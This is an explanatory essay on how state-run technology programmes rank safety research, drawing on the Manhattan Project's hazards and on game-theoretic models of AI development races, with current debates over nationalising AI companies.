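# Safety research in state-run technology programmes

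## What it means for a programme to prioritise safety research

In a state-run technology programme, a government funds and directs the development of a new technology at national scale, either in its own laboratories or through contractors. The United States built the atomic bomb this way during the Second World War, in the Manhattan Project. Governments have since run such programmes for power reactors, crewed spaceflight, the sequencing of the human genome, nanotechnology and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Each of these technologies carried hazards that nobody fully understood when the work began. The people who had to find out what could go wrong competed for money, staff and test facilities with colleagues who had a goal and often a deadline. Can a government programme give safety research real priority, and what decides whether it does?

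Governments now face the question in AI. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI. The order that launched it compares it to the Manhattan Project (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). Swiss federal money helped pay for Apertus, a public AI model that two universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025 (Schneier on Security, *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, 2026). In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a larger effort, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) covers ways to make such a project less dangerous,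 without endorsing it. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had privately pitched a government stake in AI companies to administration officials well before Senator Bernie Sanders made his own proposal in public.

Many supporters of public control expect the state to be more careful than companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the founders of both companies feared reckless corporate development but were then captured by market incentives themselves. They would turn the companies into public agencies and run the research side like a national laboratory, which Congress would scrutinise more closely than investors ever did. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. A contributor to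 an online forum, in *Should we nationalize AI development?*, argues that a single agency would have less fear of a competitor overtaking it and so could spend relatively more time on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

Daily Maverick's *The surprising new socialist inclinations of Big Tech* (2026), by contrast, raises the worry that governments which own AI companies may become reluctant to regulate them. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* similarly argues that holding shares would give the government a reason to remove regulations that hinder the companies. The same website also publishes the case for public agencies, and the two positions are compatible. A state that holds shares gains when their price rises, an incentive that an agency funded by appropriations lacks. The agency does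 still have a deadline to meet and a reputation to protect.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the arguments on both sides and finds the balance "very unclear". A single project would end the race among Western developers, but it might sharpen the race with China and make a pause politically harder. It would also remove rivals with the expertise and motive to expose malpractice. Safety is not the main concern of R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which opposes state control chiefly because it expects officials to be worse than markets at choosing technical solutions. Nearly all of these arguments are based on incentives, and the older programmes are the best available check on them.

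### Who decides

Government influence over a technology comes in degrees, and a programme is state-run once the government chooses what to build and what to study. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a staged path for the leading AI companies. It begins with reporting and model evaluation, moves on to government permission for some uses, then to classified development and government-directed allocation of computing capacity, and ends with outright seizure as an option in a crisis. The order of 2 June 2026 that Fortune describes, which asks companies to submit advanced models voluntarily for a 30-day review, belongs near the beginning of this path because the companies still make those choices themselves.

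Decisions in such a programme usually pass through five levels. The political sponsor, typically a president, prime minister or ruling party, sets the goal and often the date. The legislature approves the money and can attach conditions, including a set-aside, a share of the budget that law or policy reserves for one purpose. An agency turns the goal and the money into a list of problems to work on. The programme manager controls the schedule and decides which tests go ahead this month and which wait. Laboratories and contractors do the work and decide many of its details.

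The Genesis Mission follows the pattern. The president's order gave the Secretary of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and gave the president's science adviser another 30 days to review the list and coordinate a longer one. All of this was subject to appropriations. Both chambers of Congress then rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects and national laboratories lead 87, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*.

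The agency formally sets research priorities in its list of problems. A hazard that is not on the list is unlikely to get a budget line. A listed hazard can still go unstudied, because the sponsor's deadline leaves no time or because the programme manager moves its staff to a component that is running late. Knowledge of hazards mostly has to travel up the same chain that carries money and instructions down. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the technical teams who work directly with AI models will be the first to know of an emerging danger. Their warning must usually get past a programme manager whose schedule it threatens before it reaches anyone who can change the goal.

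The chain is different in a one-party state, where the legislature has little independent say. The Cairo Review describes how Beijing steers private AI firms, mostly without owning them, through national planning, procurement, computing allocation and administrative guidance. Such a system can move resources to safety research quickly if the leadership wants it, but when the leadership does not, outsiders can do little to press for it through the legislature.

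### Safety research and the work that resembles it

Safety research is work to find out how a technology can cause harm and how to prevent it. Three other activities often share its name or budget line. Assurance checks that a particular system meets its safety requirements before anyone uses it. Compliance means following existing safety rules. Security protects materials, designs and equipment from theft.

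A pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind of nuclear power plant, illustrates the difference. Its uranium fuel sits in thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding, and water under high pressure carries the heat away. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes, but the fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. The hot cladding reacts with steam, partly oxidises and becomes brittle. If it then shatters when the emergency cooling water arrives, the fuel can lose the arrangement that lets water reach all of it.

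Safety researchers study how hot and how oxidised fuel cladding can get before it breaks. They heat short pieces of tube in steam, quench them and squeeze them until they crack. The US limits are based on tests of this kind. In accident calculations, the cladding may not exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius), and oxidation may not consume more than 17 per cent of its thickness. In assurance, engineers take those limits as given, model a pipe break at a particular plant with its own pumps and valves, and show the regulator that the emergency system would keep the cladding within the limits. Compliance is the operator's routine after start-up, such as testing the emergency pumps on time and keeping the reactor below its licensed power. Security consists of the guards, fences and material accounts that protect the fuel from theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency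 treats security as a separate field, and the subtitle of its glossary, IAEA (2022), lists nuclear safety and nuclear security separately.

A plant can do well at assurance, compliance and security and still be less safe than everyone believes if the research behind its safety limits missed something. In the 2000s, tests at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois showed that fuel cladding absorbs hydrogen over years of service and then turns brittle at less oxidation than the 17 per cent limit allows. An auditor checking plants against the rule would not have found this, because the rule itself was at fault. These activities do overlap with research, since an assurance test that fails for no obvious reason often leads to new research.

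The distinction also applies to AI. The Genesis order requires classification controls, supply-chain security and cybersecurity, but not safety research. Those controls can keep intruders away from a model, but they do not establish whether the model behaves as its builders intend. Hastings-Woodhouse's sketch of a state AGI project gives alignment researchers, internal auditors and the people who estimate the risk of catastrophe separate places on the organisation chart.

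### Four tests of priority

Programme leaders almost always declare that safety matters, so the declaration is weak evidence. Four things that an outsider can look for are stronger:

1. Resources: the share of money, staff and facilities that goes to safety research.
2. Timing: whether results arrive before or after the programme fixes the design choices they bear on.
3. Power: whether a finding can change the design or the schedule, and who can insist that it does.
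4. Survival: what happens to the research when the budget shrinks or the deadline comes close.

The resources test should include staff and facilities because money cannot always buy them. A reactor safety group with a comfortable budget but no access to a test reactor can do little beyond calculations. In AI, the scarce facility is computing capacity.

The timing of safety research matters because acting on its findings gets more expensive as a programme proceeds. While a reactor exists only on paper, engineers can respond to a troubling result about emergency cooling by changing the drawings. Once contractors have forged the pressure vessel and poured the concrete, rearranging the plant may cost more than anyone will pay, and the same result may lead only to a cap on the reactor's power. Managers also tend to demand more proof for expensive changes, so late findings need stronger evidence.

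The power test is whether a programme needs its safety researchers' agreement to continue or only lets them write memos. People outside government recognise the need for this kind of check on companies. *Why we need a TVA for AI*, in which Kim argues for public oversight modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the US public power corporation, reports calls for golden shares that would let governments veto company decisions when public safety is at stake. A government-run programme also needs someone with a veto, and the person responsible for the schedule is a poor candidate.

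Perhaps the hardest test of a programme's commitment to safety research is whether it protects that research when other work falls behind or money is short. If a manager moves engineers from safety research to a late component, the component improves this year, but the effects of the lost research may not show for a decade, or ever. Budget cuts therefore show how managers rank safety research, regardless of what they wrote in the mission statement. If a programme's total budget falls by 10% and its safety research budget falls by 40%, its managers have ranked safety research below other work.

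The budget share, a single number that is often public, is unreliable on its own because it depends on what officials count as safety research. The largest award in the first Genesis round is a three-year, $60 million project that the department, as quoted by MeriTalk, says will help "deliver nuclear facilities faster and safer while cutting operating costs". An official could classify all of that money as safety research, or a third of it, or none. If the money comes out of the $293 million available for the round, the choice changes the safety share by as much as 20 percentage points. The project also concerns reactor safety, and using AI to make reactors safer may be excellent work without adding anything to what is known about the hazards of AI.

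Cost is also a poor guide to the worth of safety research. The US government built an entire small reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, to test a working core in coolant-loss accidents. Heating short lengths of cladding in a laboratory furnace costs a tiny fraction of that, but furnace experiments showed that a licensing limit was too lenient for ageing fuel. Neither kind of experiment could replace the other, yet the furnace work would hardly show in the accounts. Safety research's share of spending also depends on which total is used. In a programme that spends most of its money on construction, safety research might make up 2 per cent of all spending but half of research spending.

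### The limits of historical comparison

There have been few programmes of this size, so comparisons between them can be misleading even when the underlying effect is large. Suppose that good arrangements cut a programme's chance of a major accident from 40 per cent to 20 per cent, and that we compare three programmes with good arrangements to three without. The group with good arrangements would have fewer accidents only about 54 per cent of the time. The groups would tie about 30 per cent of the time, and the group with good arrangements would have more accidents about 15 per cent of the time. Real cases are harder to compare, because most of the well-documented ones are American and programmes differ in several ways at once. A programme with a strong safety authority may also have had more money or a more patient sponsor, and nobody can rerun it without those advantages to isolate the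 authority's effect.

Some warnings are also better documented than others. After a disaster, a commission of inquiry collects the memos, questions the managers and publishes what it finds. When researchers catch a hazard early, the only record may be a little-read technical report or a revised drawing. Historians therefore know a good deal about warnings that managers ignored before an accident, less about warnings that managers heeded, and least about warnings that turned out to be wrong. If we look only at the first kind, every ignored warning looks like negligence. The absence of accidents is also weak evidence of good safety research, since the programme may have been lucky.

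The Cairo Review reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, rejects any likeness between AI chips and atomic bombs, on the grounds that chips have countless civilian uses and he would recommend them to his own family. The article partly agrees, arguing that nuclear analogies push governments towards treating a general-purpose technology as a weapon. That is a fair objection to borrowing nuclear policy wholesale, but it has less force against a narrower lesson about how a deadline puts pressure on a research budget, which does not depend on what the programme is building.

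A more serious difference between AI and nuclear programmes is that AI developers may not know when the dangerous step will come. The builders of a bomb or a reactor know roughly when it will come, because somebody has to detonate the device or start the chain reaction, and they can try to finish the relevant research first. According to the Cairo Review, AI that improves itself will probably have no single moment like the Trinity nuclear test of 1945. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that new capabilities can surprise a model's own developers and that a catastrophe could begin during training, before any release. The timing test is therefore harder to apply to AI, because nobody can say with confidence which step the research has to come before.

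## How goals and deadlines decide which hazards are studied: the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project's single goal was to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. The US Army took charge of it in 1942 under General Leslie Groves and had spent about $2 billion by the end of 1945. The parts of the project depended on one another. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, chemists there separated it from the spent fuel, and physicists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, turned it into a bomb. If the first reactor started a month late, the plutonium bomb would probably be a month late too.

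A programme's critical path is the chain of tasks in which any delay delays the whole programme. The term came after the Manhattan Project, in the late 1950s, when engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that had built Hanford, helped devise a way to calculate the path. A manager with a fixed date watches the tasks on the path closely and tends to treat everything else as a reserve to draw on. Suppose he has one spare chemist. Her work on the reactor might bring the bomb a week sooner, while a study of how plutonium settles in human bone would not change the date. He sends her to the reactor, and he will have the same reason to keep her there next month.

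Managers come to judge hazards by their effect on the deadline. If a hazard could stop the programme, someone starts work on it at once. Research on cancers that take twenty years to develop, or on dangers to people living outside the site, can be postponed without missing the deadline. Managers also consider how long a precaution would take, as well as how much it would cost, so they readily approve a calculation that a few theorists can finish without delaying other work.

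### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, before the Los Alamos laboratory existed, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the air. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei, the fusion would release more heat, and the reaction could spread around the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took this worry to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theoretical division. They worked through the physics and concluded that the air would not ignite. A different answer would have ended the programme. Finding the answer took only a few theorists, who were already studying fusion because Teller wanted to build a hydrogen bomb.

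Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in August 1946, in Los Alamos report LA-602. A fire spreads only if the burning material produces energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates at each temperature.

Each nitrogen nucleus gains energy at a rate proportional to the density of nitrogen, the speed at which the nuclei meet, the energy each reaction releases and the cross-section (the effective target area one nucleus presents to another). Nobody had measured the cross-section for two nitrogen nuclei, so the three physicists assumed the worst wherever they were unsure. They supposed that the nuclei reacted whenever they touched, which gave a cross-section of 2 barns (a barn is a trillionth of a trillionth of a square centimetre), and that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), all of which stayed in the nearby air.

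Hot nuclei also lose energy to electrons, and fast electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to that radiation, so the energy escapes. Even on the pessimistic assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter and was narrowest at around 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees.

The heated region would have to be large enough to keep the fast particles from escaping, and the report's example is a sphere 57 metres in radius. To heat that much air to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to fission about 1,500 tonnes of material completely and put all of its energy into the air. The core of the first bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In a much larger sphere, the escaping X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

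The three physicists were confident but did not claim proof, and they ended by calling for more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Teller had already told Enrico Fermi, in a letter of October 1945, that the risk had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Konopinski and Teller also appear to have written an unpublished report on the subject in 1943. Still, LA-602 came out thirteen months after the first explosion, and the project had by then gone ahead on an answer that was good enough to proceed, leaving the thorough version for later.

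### Health physics at Chicago

Radiation also got early attention. In February 1942 the University of Chicago set up the Metallurgical Laboratory to study plutonium and design reactors, and it soon had a Health Division under Dr Robert Stone. Its staff knew that radioactive material was dangerous. In the 1920s, women who painted watch dials with radium had licked their brushes to a point, and many later developed bone disease or cancer. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which examined the project's medical research in its 1995 report to President Clinton, attributes dozens of deaths to the careless handling of a few pounds of radium, and the project was about to produce far more radioactive material than that.

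Within the Health Division, the physicist Ernest Wollan led a group of eight that coined the name "health physics" (Health Physics Society, 2024). The National Park Service's *Health Physics* explains that the name was vague in order to hide the programme's purpose. According to *It Belonged to Wollan*, published by ORAU, a university consortium at Oak Ridge, the group were the first people to work on radiation safety full time. Pocket instruments often gave wrong readings, so in September 1942 Wollan and a colleague began to develop a better way to measure doses, using photographic film. This safety research began before the first reactor ran on 2 December.

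The medical programme's early start fits the project's need to stay on schedule. Scientists at Chicago would handle radioactive material from the beginning, and the project could not easily replace them if they fell ill. The official history of the medical programme, Manhattan District (1946), states that its purpose was to "facilitate progress of the Project by safeguarding the health of the employees". The person who runs a project's schedule has a reason to support safety research that protects it, but that reason does not extend to research on slower or more distant harms.

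The Health Division had little power, however. The Nuclear Museum describes it as small, isolated and dependent on the Army for money and permission to do research. Builders were already at work on the plants while doctors still disagreed about how much radiation was dangerous, and there was pressure to accept the limits that industry had used before the war. In the spring of 1943 Groves decided to create a separate military medical programme, which was later led by Stafford Warren, a radiologist from Rochester. Relations with Stone's group soon grew strained. According to the museum, Warren put speed first. He was also Groves's confidant and personal physician, so he could take medical advice directly to Groves, but he depended on Groves and might need to delay his schedule.

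The share of the project's money that went to safety research is hard to estimate, and any precise figure should come with an explanation of how it was calculated. The Manhattan District history lists costs separately for different sites and services, and much of the medical work it covers was ordinary care for towns that the Army had built. Clinics, dentists and a veterinary service come under the same medical programme as research on plutonium. At the Oak Ridge plants that enriched uranium by diffusion, patients made about 15,000 visits a month at full production, and about 65 per cent of that care was unrelated to their jobs. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had a total budget of about $31 million from 1943 to 1946, about 1.5 per cent of the project's $2 billion. Health research was only part of the laboratory's work, so this is a rough upper limit on what Chicago spent on it. Rochester,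 Oak Ridge, California and other centres also studied radiation hazards, so the limit does not apply to the whole project.

### The spare channels at Hanford

The best-known precaution at Hanford protected the reactor's output. A reactor keeps running only if enough of the neutrons from each round of fission go on to split more uranium. Cooling water, aluminium tubes and control rods absorb some of them, and Hanford's designers had very few to spare. In the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist who worked on the design, put the total excess at about 2 per cent.

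The physicist John Wheeler worried that fission might create something that absorbed the remaining neutrons. He calculated that a fission product would cause serious trouble only if its cross-section for capturing neutrons was above about 150,000 barns. The highest known was around 50,000. Wheeler and Babcock visited the smaller reactor at Oak Ridge to look for signs of such a substance, but the operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough to detect it. Babcock thought he had the authority to insist on better measurements but did not, because he needed the operators' goodwill. Decades later, he was still unsure whether he had been right.

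The question came up again when a manufacturer was about to ship the blocks for the reactor's shield. Workers would load uranium through holes in these blocks, and drilling more holes would be difficult once the blocks reached Hanford. On a Saturday afternoon, Babcock and George Graves, the assistant technical director, asked DuPont's manufacturing managers to raise the number of fuel channels from 1,500 to 2,004. Babcock argued that small changes during construction were already using up the spare neutrons, and that extra fuel would make up for this and anything else that went wrong. The managers were only half convinced, but they agreed when the manufacturer told them the change would take about a week. Babcock believed they would have refused if it had meant a year's delay.

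The first reactor started in September 1944, ran for some hours, and stopped. It later restarted, then stopped again. Wheeler and his colleagues traced the trouble to xenon-135. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, and the xenon captures neutrons until the chain reaction stops. While the reactor is shut down, the xenon decays with a half-life of about nine hours, and the reaction can start again. Xenon-135's cross-section for capturing neutrons turned out to be around 3.5 million barns, more than twenty times the level Wheeler had considered dangerous.

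The engineers loaded uranium into the spare channels and got enough extra neutrons to overcome the xenon. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the reactor discharged its first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day 1944. Babcock estimated that the original design would at first have produced at most about 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of the planned 250. The spare channels may therefore have saved the project months.

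Accounts differ on who deserves the credit for the extra channels. The Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* gives most of it to Graves. Physics Today's *notes on hanford reactor start up* instead credits Hood Worthington, another DuPont engineer, who followed normal practice in the chemical industry and added a third to the capacity, which closely matches the increase from 1,500 channels to 2,004. A later technical report, *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile*, confirms that the designers allowed for an unknown absorber. DuPont, an industrial contractor, insisted on the margin even though some of the scientists, who knew the physics better, had complained that it was being too cautious.

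Research had not removed the uncertainty, because the Oak Ridge measurements failed. DuPont instead paid for a margin large enough to cover what it did not know. This approach works when a single precaution protects against many possible faults and costs little. It would not have helped with questions such as how much plutonium a person can safely absorb, where setting a generous margin requires knowing roughly where the danger begins.

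### Fallout from the Trinity test

On 16 July 1945 the project tested its plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had named the test Trinity. The project needed the test before it could use the bomb, because the design, in which explosives crush a plutonium core from all sides, was untried. The test also had a diplomatic deadline. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, links it to the Potsdam Conference, where President Truman was about to meet Churchill and Stalin.

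A successful test was certain to produce radioactive dust, but detailed discussion of where the dust would go came late. According to the National Security Archive, the physicists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned only weeks before the test that it could fall on nearby towns in dangerous amounts and force people to leave. Nobody had needed to know this earlier, because the bomb could explode without an answer.

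In response to the warning, the Army prepared evacuation plans and sent monitors into the surrounding country. The Health Group had 35 people, according to *Radiation Safety at the Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*, and its head, Dr Louis Hempelmann, reported to the test director. *Trinity Test* lists it as one of seven groups, and most of the others were there to measure the explosion or the weather. The Health Group's job was monitoring and first aid rather than research on fallout.

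Under Hempelmann's plan for the test, *Health and Monitoring Organization and Preparations*, the doctors could advise, but the test director would decide whether scientists could do hazardous work. Hempelmann told his staff to avoid giving direct orders except in an emergency. He advised people not to accept more than 5 roentgens, a unit of radiation exposure, at one time. The Nuclear Museum calls this figure somewhat arbitrary and fifty times the official standard of the day.

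The Trinity bomb was more powerful than expected. Its cloud drifted north-northeast, dropping fission products. OSTI's *trinity safety*, from the US Department of Energy's technical information office, describes the fallout beyond the test site as heavy. The Army's survey before the test had missed several ranch families, who were exposed to significant radiation over the next two weeks. They showed little outward injury, but cattle suffered burns and lost hair. Wright Langham, a Los Alamos chemist, later recalled that teams had come close to evacuating people.

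The survey's failure to find occupied ranches was a failure of fieldwork as much as of physics. More time might have fixed it, but time before Trinity was what the project was least willing to give up, and the families who would have benefited from a delay did not know there was anything to ask for.

### Experiments by hand

Two physicists at Los Alamos died because of a hazard that physicists there understood. A bomb's plutonium core is not quite large enough to sustain a chain reaction on its own, but surrounding it with material that reflects neutrons back into it can make the reaction run out of control almost instantly. The designers needed to know exactly how much reflector this took, so the physicists added it by hand, piece by piece, while watching their instruments.

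On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night when he dropped a tungsten carbide brick onto a nearly complete pile around a core. He took the pile apart and died of radiation sickness 25 days later. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core. He was lowering a beryllium shell over it, using only a screwdriver blade to hold the gap open, when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later. Seven other people were in the room during the accident. Los Alamos then stopped assembling cores by hand and built equipment that physicists could operate from about a quarter of a mile away.

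Slotin already knew most of what more research could have told him. He needed apparatus whose parts would drop away from each other when something went wrong, and the laboratory could have built it sooner. Hand methods were quick and had worked many times. An accident would probably kill the operator, and perhaps the people beside him, but would leave the core intact and the programme on schedule. In May 1946 there was still a date to meet, because the military planned to test bombs at Bikini Atoll that July. A war no longer depended on meeting it, but habits formed under a deadline can persist after it has passed.

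### The plutonium injections

The project did study plutonium poisoning, and wronged people in the process. Glenn Seaborg, who had led the discovery of plutonium, wrote to Stone in January 1944 that even a milligram or less in the body might be very harmful. He asked for a programme to trace plutonium through the body and thought it should have the "very highest priority". Experiments on rats began at Berkeley. That August a glass vial burst in the face of Don Mastick, a young chemist at Los Alamos, and he swallowed part of the laboratory's entire supply of plutonium, then 10 milligrams. Hempelmann pumped Mastick's stomach but could not tell how much plutonium was left in his body.

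Doctors could measure plutonium in urine, but to estimate the amount in the body they had to know what fraction a person excretes each day. Animal experiments gave only an approximate answer. By March 1945, urine samples suggested that the amount in some Los Alamos workers' bodies might be near or above one microgram, which the laboratory would soon adopt as its limit. Hempelmann recommended injecting a hospital patient with a known amount of plutonium, and Oppenheimer endorsed the proposal.

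Between 1945 and 1947 doctors injected eighteen patients with plutonium, eleven at the University of Rochester and the others in Chicago, California and Oak Ridge. None could expect any medical benefit. In 1974 investigators examined sixteen of the patients' charts and found evidence of consent in only one, for an injection given in 1947 after a new rule required consent. The doctors chose some patients because they were likely to die before the plutonium could cause cancer. Others had been misdiagnosed or lived much longer than expected, and a few were still alive more than twenty years later. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments could not establish whether the plutonium had physically harmed any particular patient.

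The experiments achieved their scientific purpose. Langham used the results to model how excretion relates to the amount of plutonium in the body, and ACHRE found that doctors had used his model, with changes, almost universally since 1950. The safe limit also changed. The project began with a tentative limit of 5 micrograms, derived from radium, and cut it to 1 microgram in 1945. In 1949 a conference of American, British and Canadian experts proposed 0.1 micrograms because animal studies had suggested that plutonium was up to fifteen times as toxic as radium. Langham objected that such a low limit could add millions of dollars to the cost of new buildings, and in January 1950 officials settled on 0.5 micrograms at a meeting that left no minutes. Workers had therefore spent much of the war under a provisional limit ten times higher than the final one.

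ACHRE accepted that the doctors wanted to protect workers and national security, but judged the plutonium injections unethical. National security might have justified hiding the name of the substance, but not using patients without their knowledge or letting them think they were receiving treatment. The committee also pointed out that using volunteers was an alternative, because people later wrote to the government offering themselves for radiation research. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over in 1947, kept the injections hidden for reasons that ACHRE found were not directly related to national security. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity appears to explain the secrecy better.

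The injections would count in the project's favour if it were judged only by resources and results, because those measures don't show who bore the risk. A programme can give safety research high priority and still place the risk on its least powerful people, especially if nobody outside can ask who the subjects are.

### Neglect or selection?

The Manhattan Project was careful about some hazards, although people often assume that crash programmes neglect safety. It hired the first full-time radiation protection staff anywhere, examined a remote chance of global catastrophe before it had a laboratory to build the bomb in, and added 504 fuel channels as a precaution against a danger no one could identify. It was much less careful about towns downwind and hospital patients.

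The size of the danger might explain this pattern as well as the critical path does, since anyone would study the worst hazard first. The case of the atmosphere cannot separate the two explanations, because igniting it would have ended both the world and the programme. Comparing xenon with fallout does help to separate them. Xenon threatened plutonium output but no one's health, and DuPont accepted a week's delay to guard against it. Fallout threatened whole towns, and the project made its main plans for it in the last weeks before the test. The comparison is imperfect, because engineers had an easy remedy for an unknown absorber and no equally easy one for the wind. Even so, harm to people is a poor predictor of which of these two hazards got attention first.

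A hazard's effect on the schedule does not fully explain whether it was studied. Seaborg's warning about plutonium led to animal studies well before any worker had fallen ill, and the cancers he had reason to fear would have appeared long after the war. In the cases here, the people with enough standing to get an awkward question onto the agenda were scientists or engineers inside the project, and the ranchers had no comparable advocate.

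It would be wrong to treat the Manhattan Project's tolerance for risk as typical, because the project took place during a world war. Soldiers were dying every day, officials feared a German bomb, and almost any delay could seem likely to cause more deaths than it prevented. A civilian programme in peacetime faces nothing like that pressure. The project is therefore better evidence of how goals and deadlines affect which hazards are studied than of how strong that effect will be elsewhere. But the war also helped Groves get money and skilled people that a peacetime safety group would struggle to obtain, so a programme with a milder deadline and a tight budget might do less health research than his did.

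The war does not explain everything. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity, and by then Allied investigators had found that it was far from building a bomb. The original reason for the hurry had gone, but the project did not slow down. Some of the injections, and Slotin's death, came after Japan had also surrendered.

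## How rivalry and hard-to-measure results reduce safety effort: two models

Fear of a rival can explain why a programme neglects safety, but not easily why the Manhattan Project kept up its pace once Germany was no longer a rival. Two simple models help separate the possible causes. In the race model, developers give up safety to stay ahead of each other. In the multitask model, a manager neglects safety research because its funders cannot see its results, which can happen even without a rival.

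### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

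A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and that both know both capabilities. The leader is ahead by some margin, the lead, and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − lead, which is then also its chance of success. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only if

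s − lead > s(1 − e), or, rearranged, s > lead/e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing the race, which is s = lead/e, or full safety if lead/e is 1 or more. Neither team can then do better by changing only its own choice, so the two choices form a Nash equilibrium.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If it chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level of just under 0.3, and would do so because it gets nothing if the leader wins. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.2 if it lets the leader win and slightly less if it overtakes, so it has no reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose full safety and still win.

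Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the danger changes with what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters more than corner-cutting. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
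| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team cannot react to a close rival it does not know about. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever its lead is small. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the largest risks. This can be safer or more dangerous than full knowledge, depending on how hostile the teams are and how much skill matters.

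Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. If all teams know each other's capability, and enmity and maximum capability are both 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent, because the two best teams are likely to be closer together. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner of a large field is then likely to be very capable and have little reason to take risks.

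Safety measures often don't reduce speed unit for unit, although everything above assumes they do. Car makers advertise their crash ratings, and the spare fuel channels at Hanford caused about a week's delay but may have saved the Manhattan Project months. The race model applies to precautions that only slow a programme down, such as an extra year of testing before a launch.

### Fewer rivals at home, a more hostile one abroad

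A state programme that absorbs a country's developers can change both the lead and the enmity. If two domestic companies are 0.05 apart and enmity is 0.5, the leading company chooses a safety level of 0.1. If the government then merges them and the nearest rival is a foreign programme 0.3 behind, the merged project could choose 0.6 at the same enmity. But foreign governments may fear a national project more than they feared a company, and if enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3.

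That would still be three times the level that the companies chose. If the foreign programme had been only 0.05 behind, the same rise in enmity would leave safety at 0.05, half its level before the merger. The foreign government might also shorten the lead by merging its own developers in response. Resolving the dispute over a single Western project therefore depends partly on the size of the West's lead, which is hard to measure, and on the level of enmity, which is even harder to measure.

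Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared a US national project with continued private development under light regulation. They expect that a national project could impose safeguards centrally but would bring an arms race. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases, and the risk of war as higher with the national project. These ratings are the judgements of two authors who favour an international halt, but the ratings fit a model in which greater hostility abroad can cancel the gains from removing domestic rivals.

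Enmity combines two reasons for haste that the economist Li Gan separates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Each company wants the commercial prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds for everyone. Gan's model covers the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing they use to make models more capable would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent, largely because safety researchers would have more time to learn before each new level of capability.

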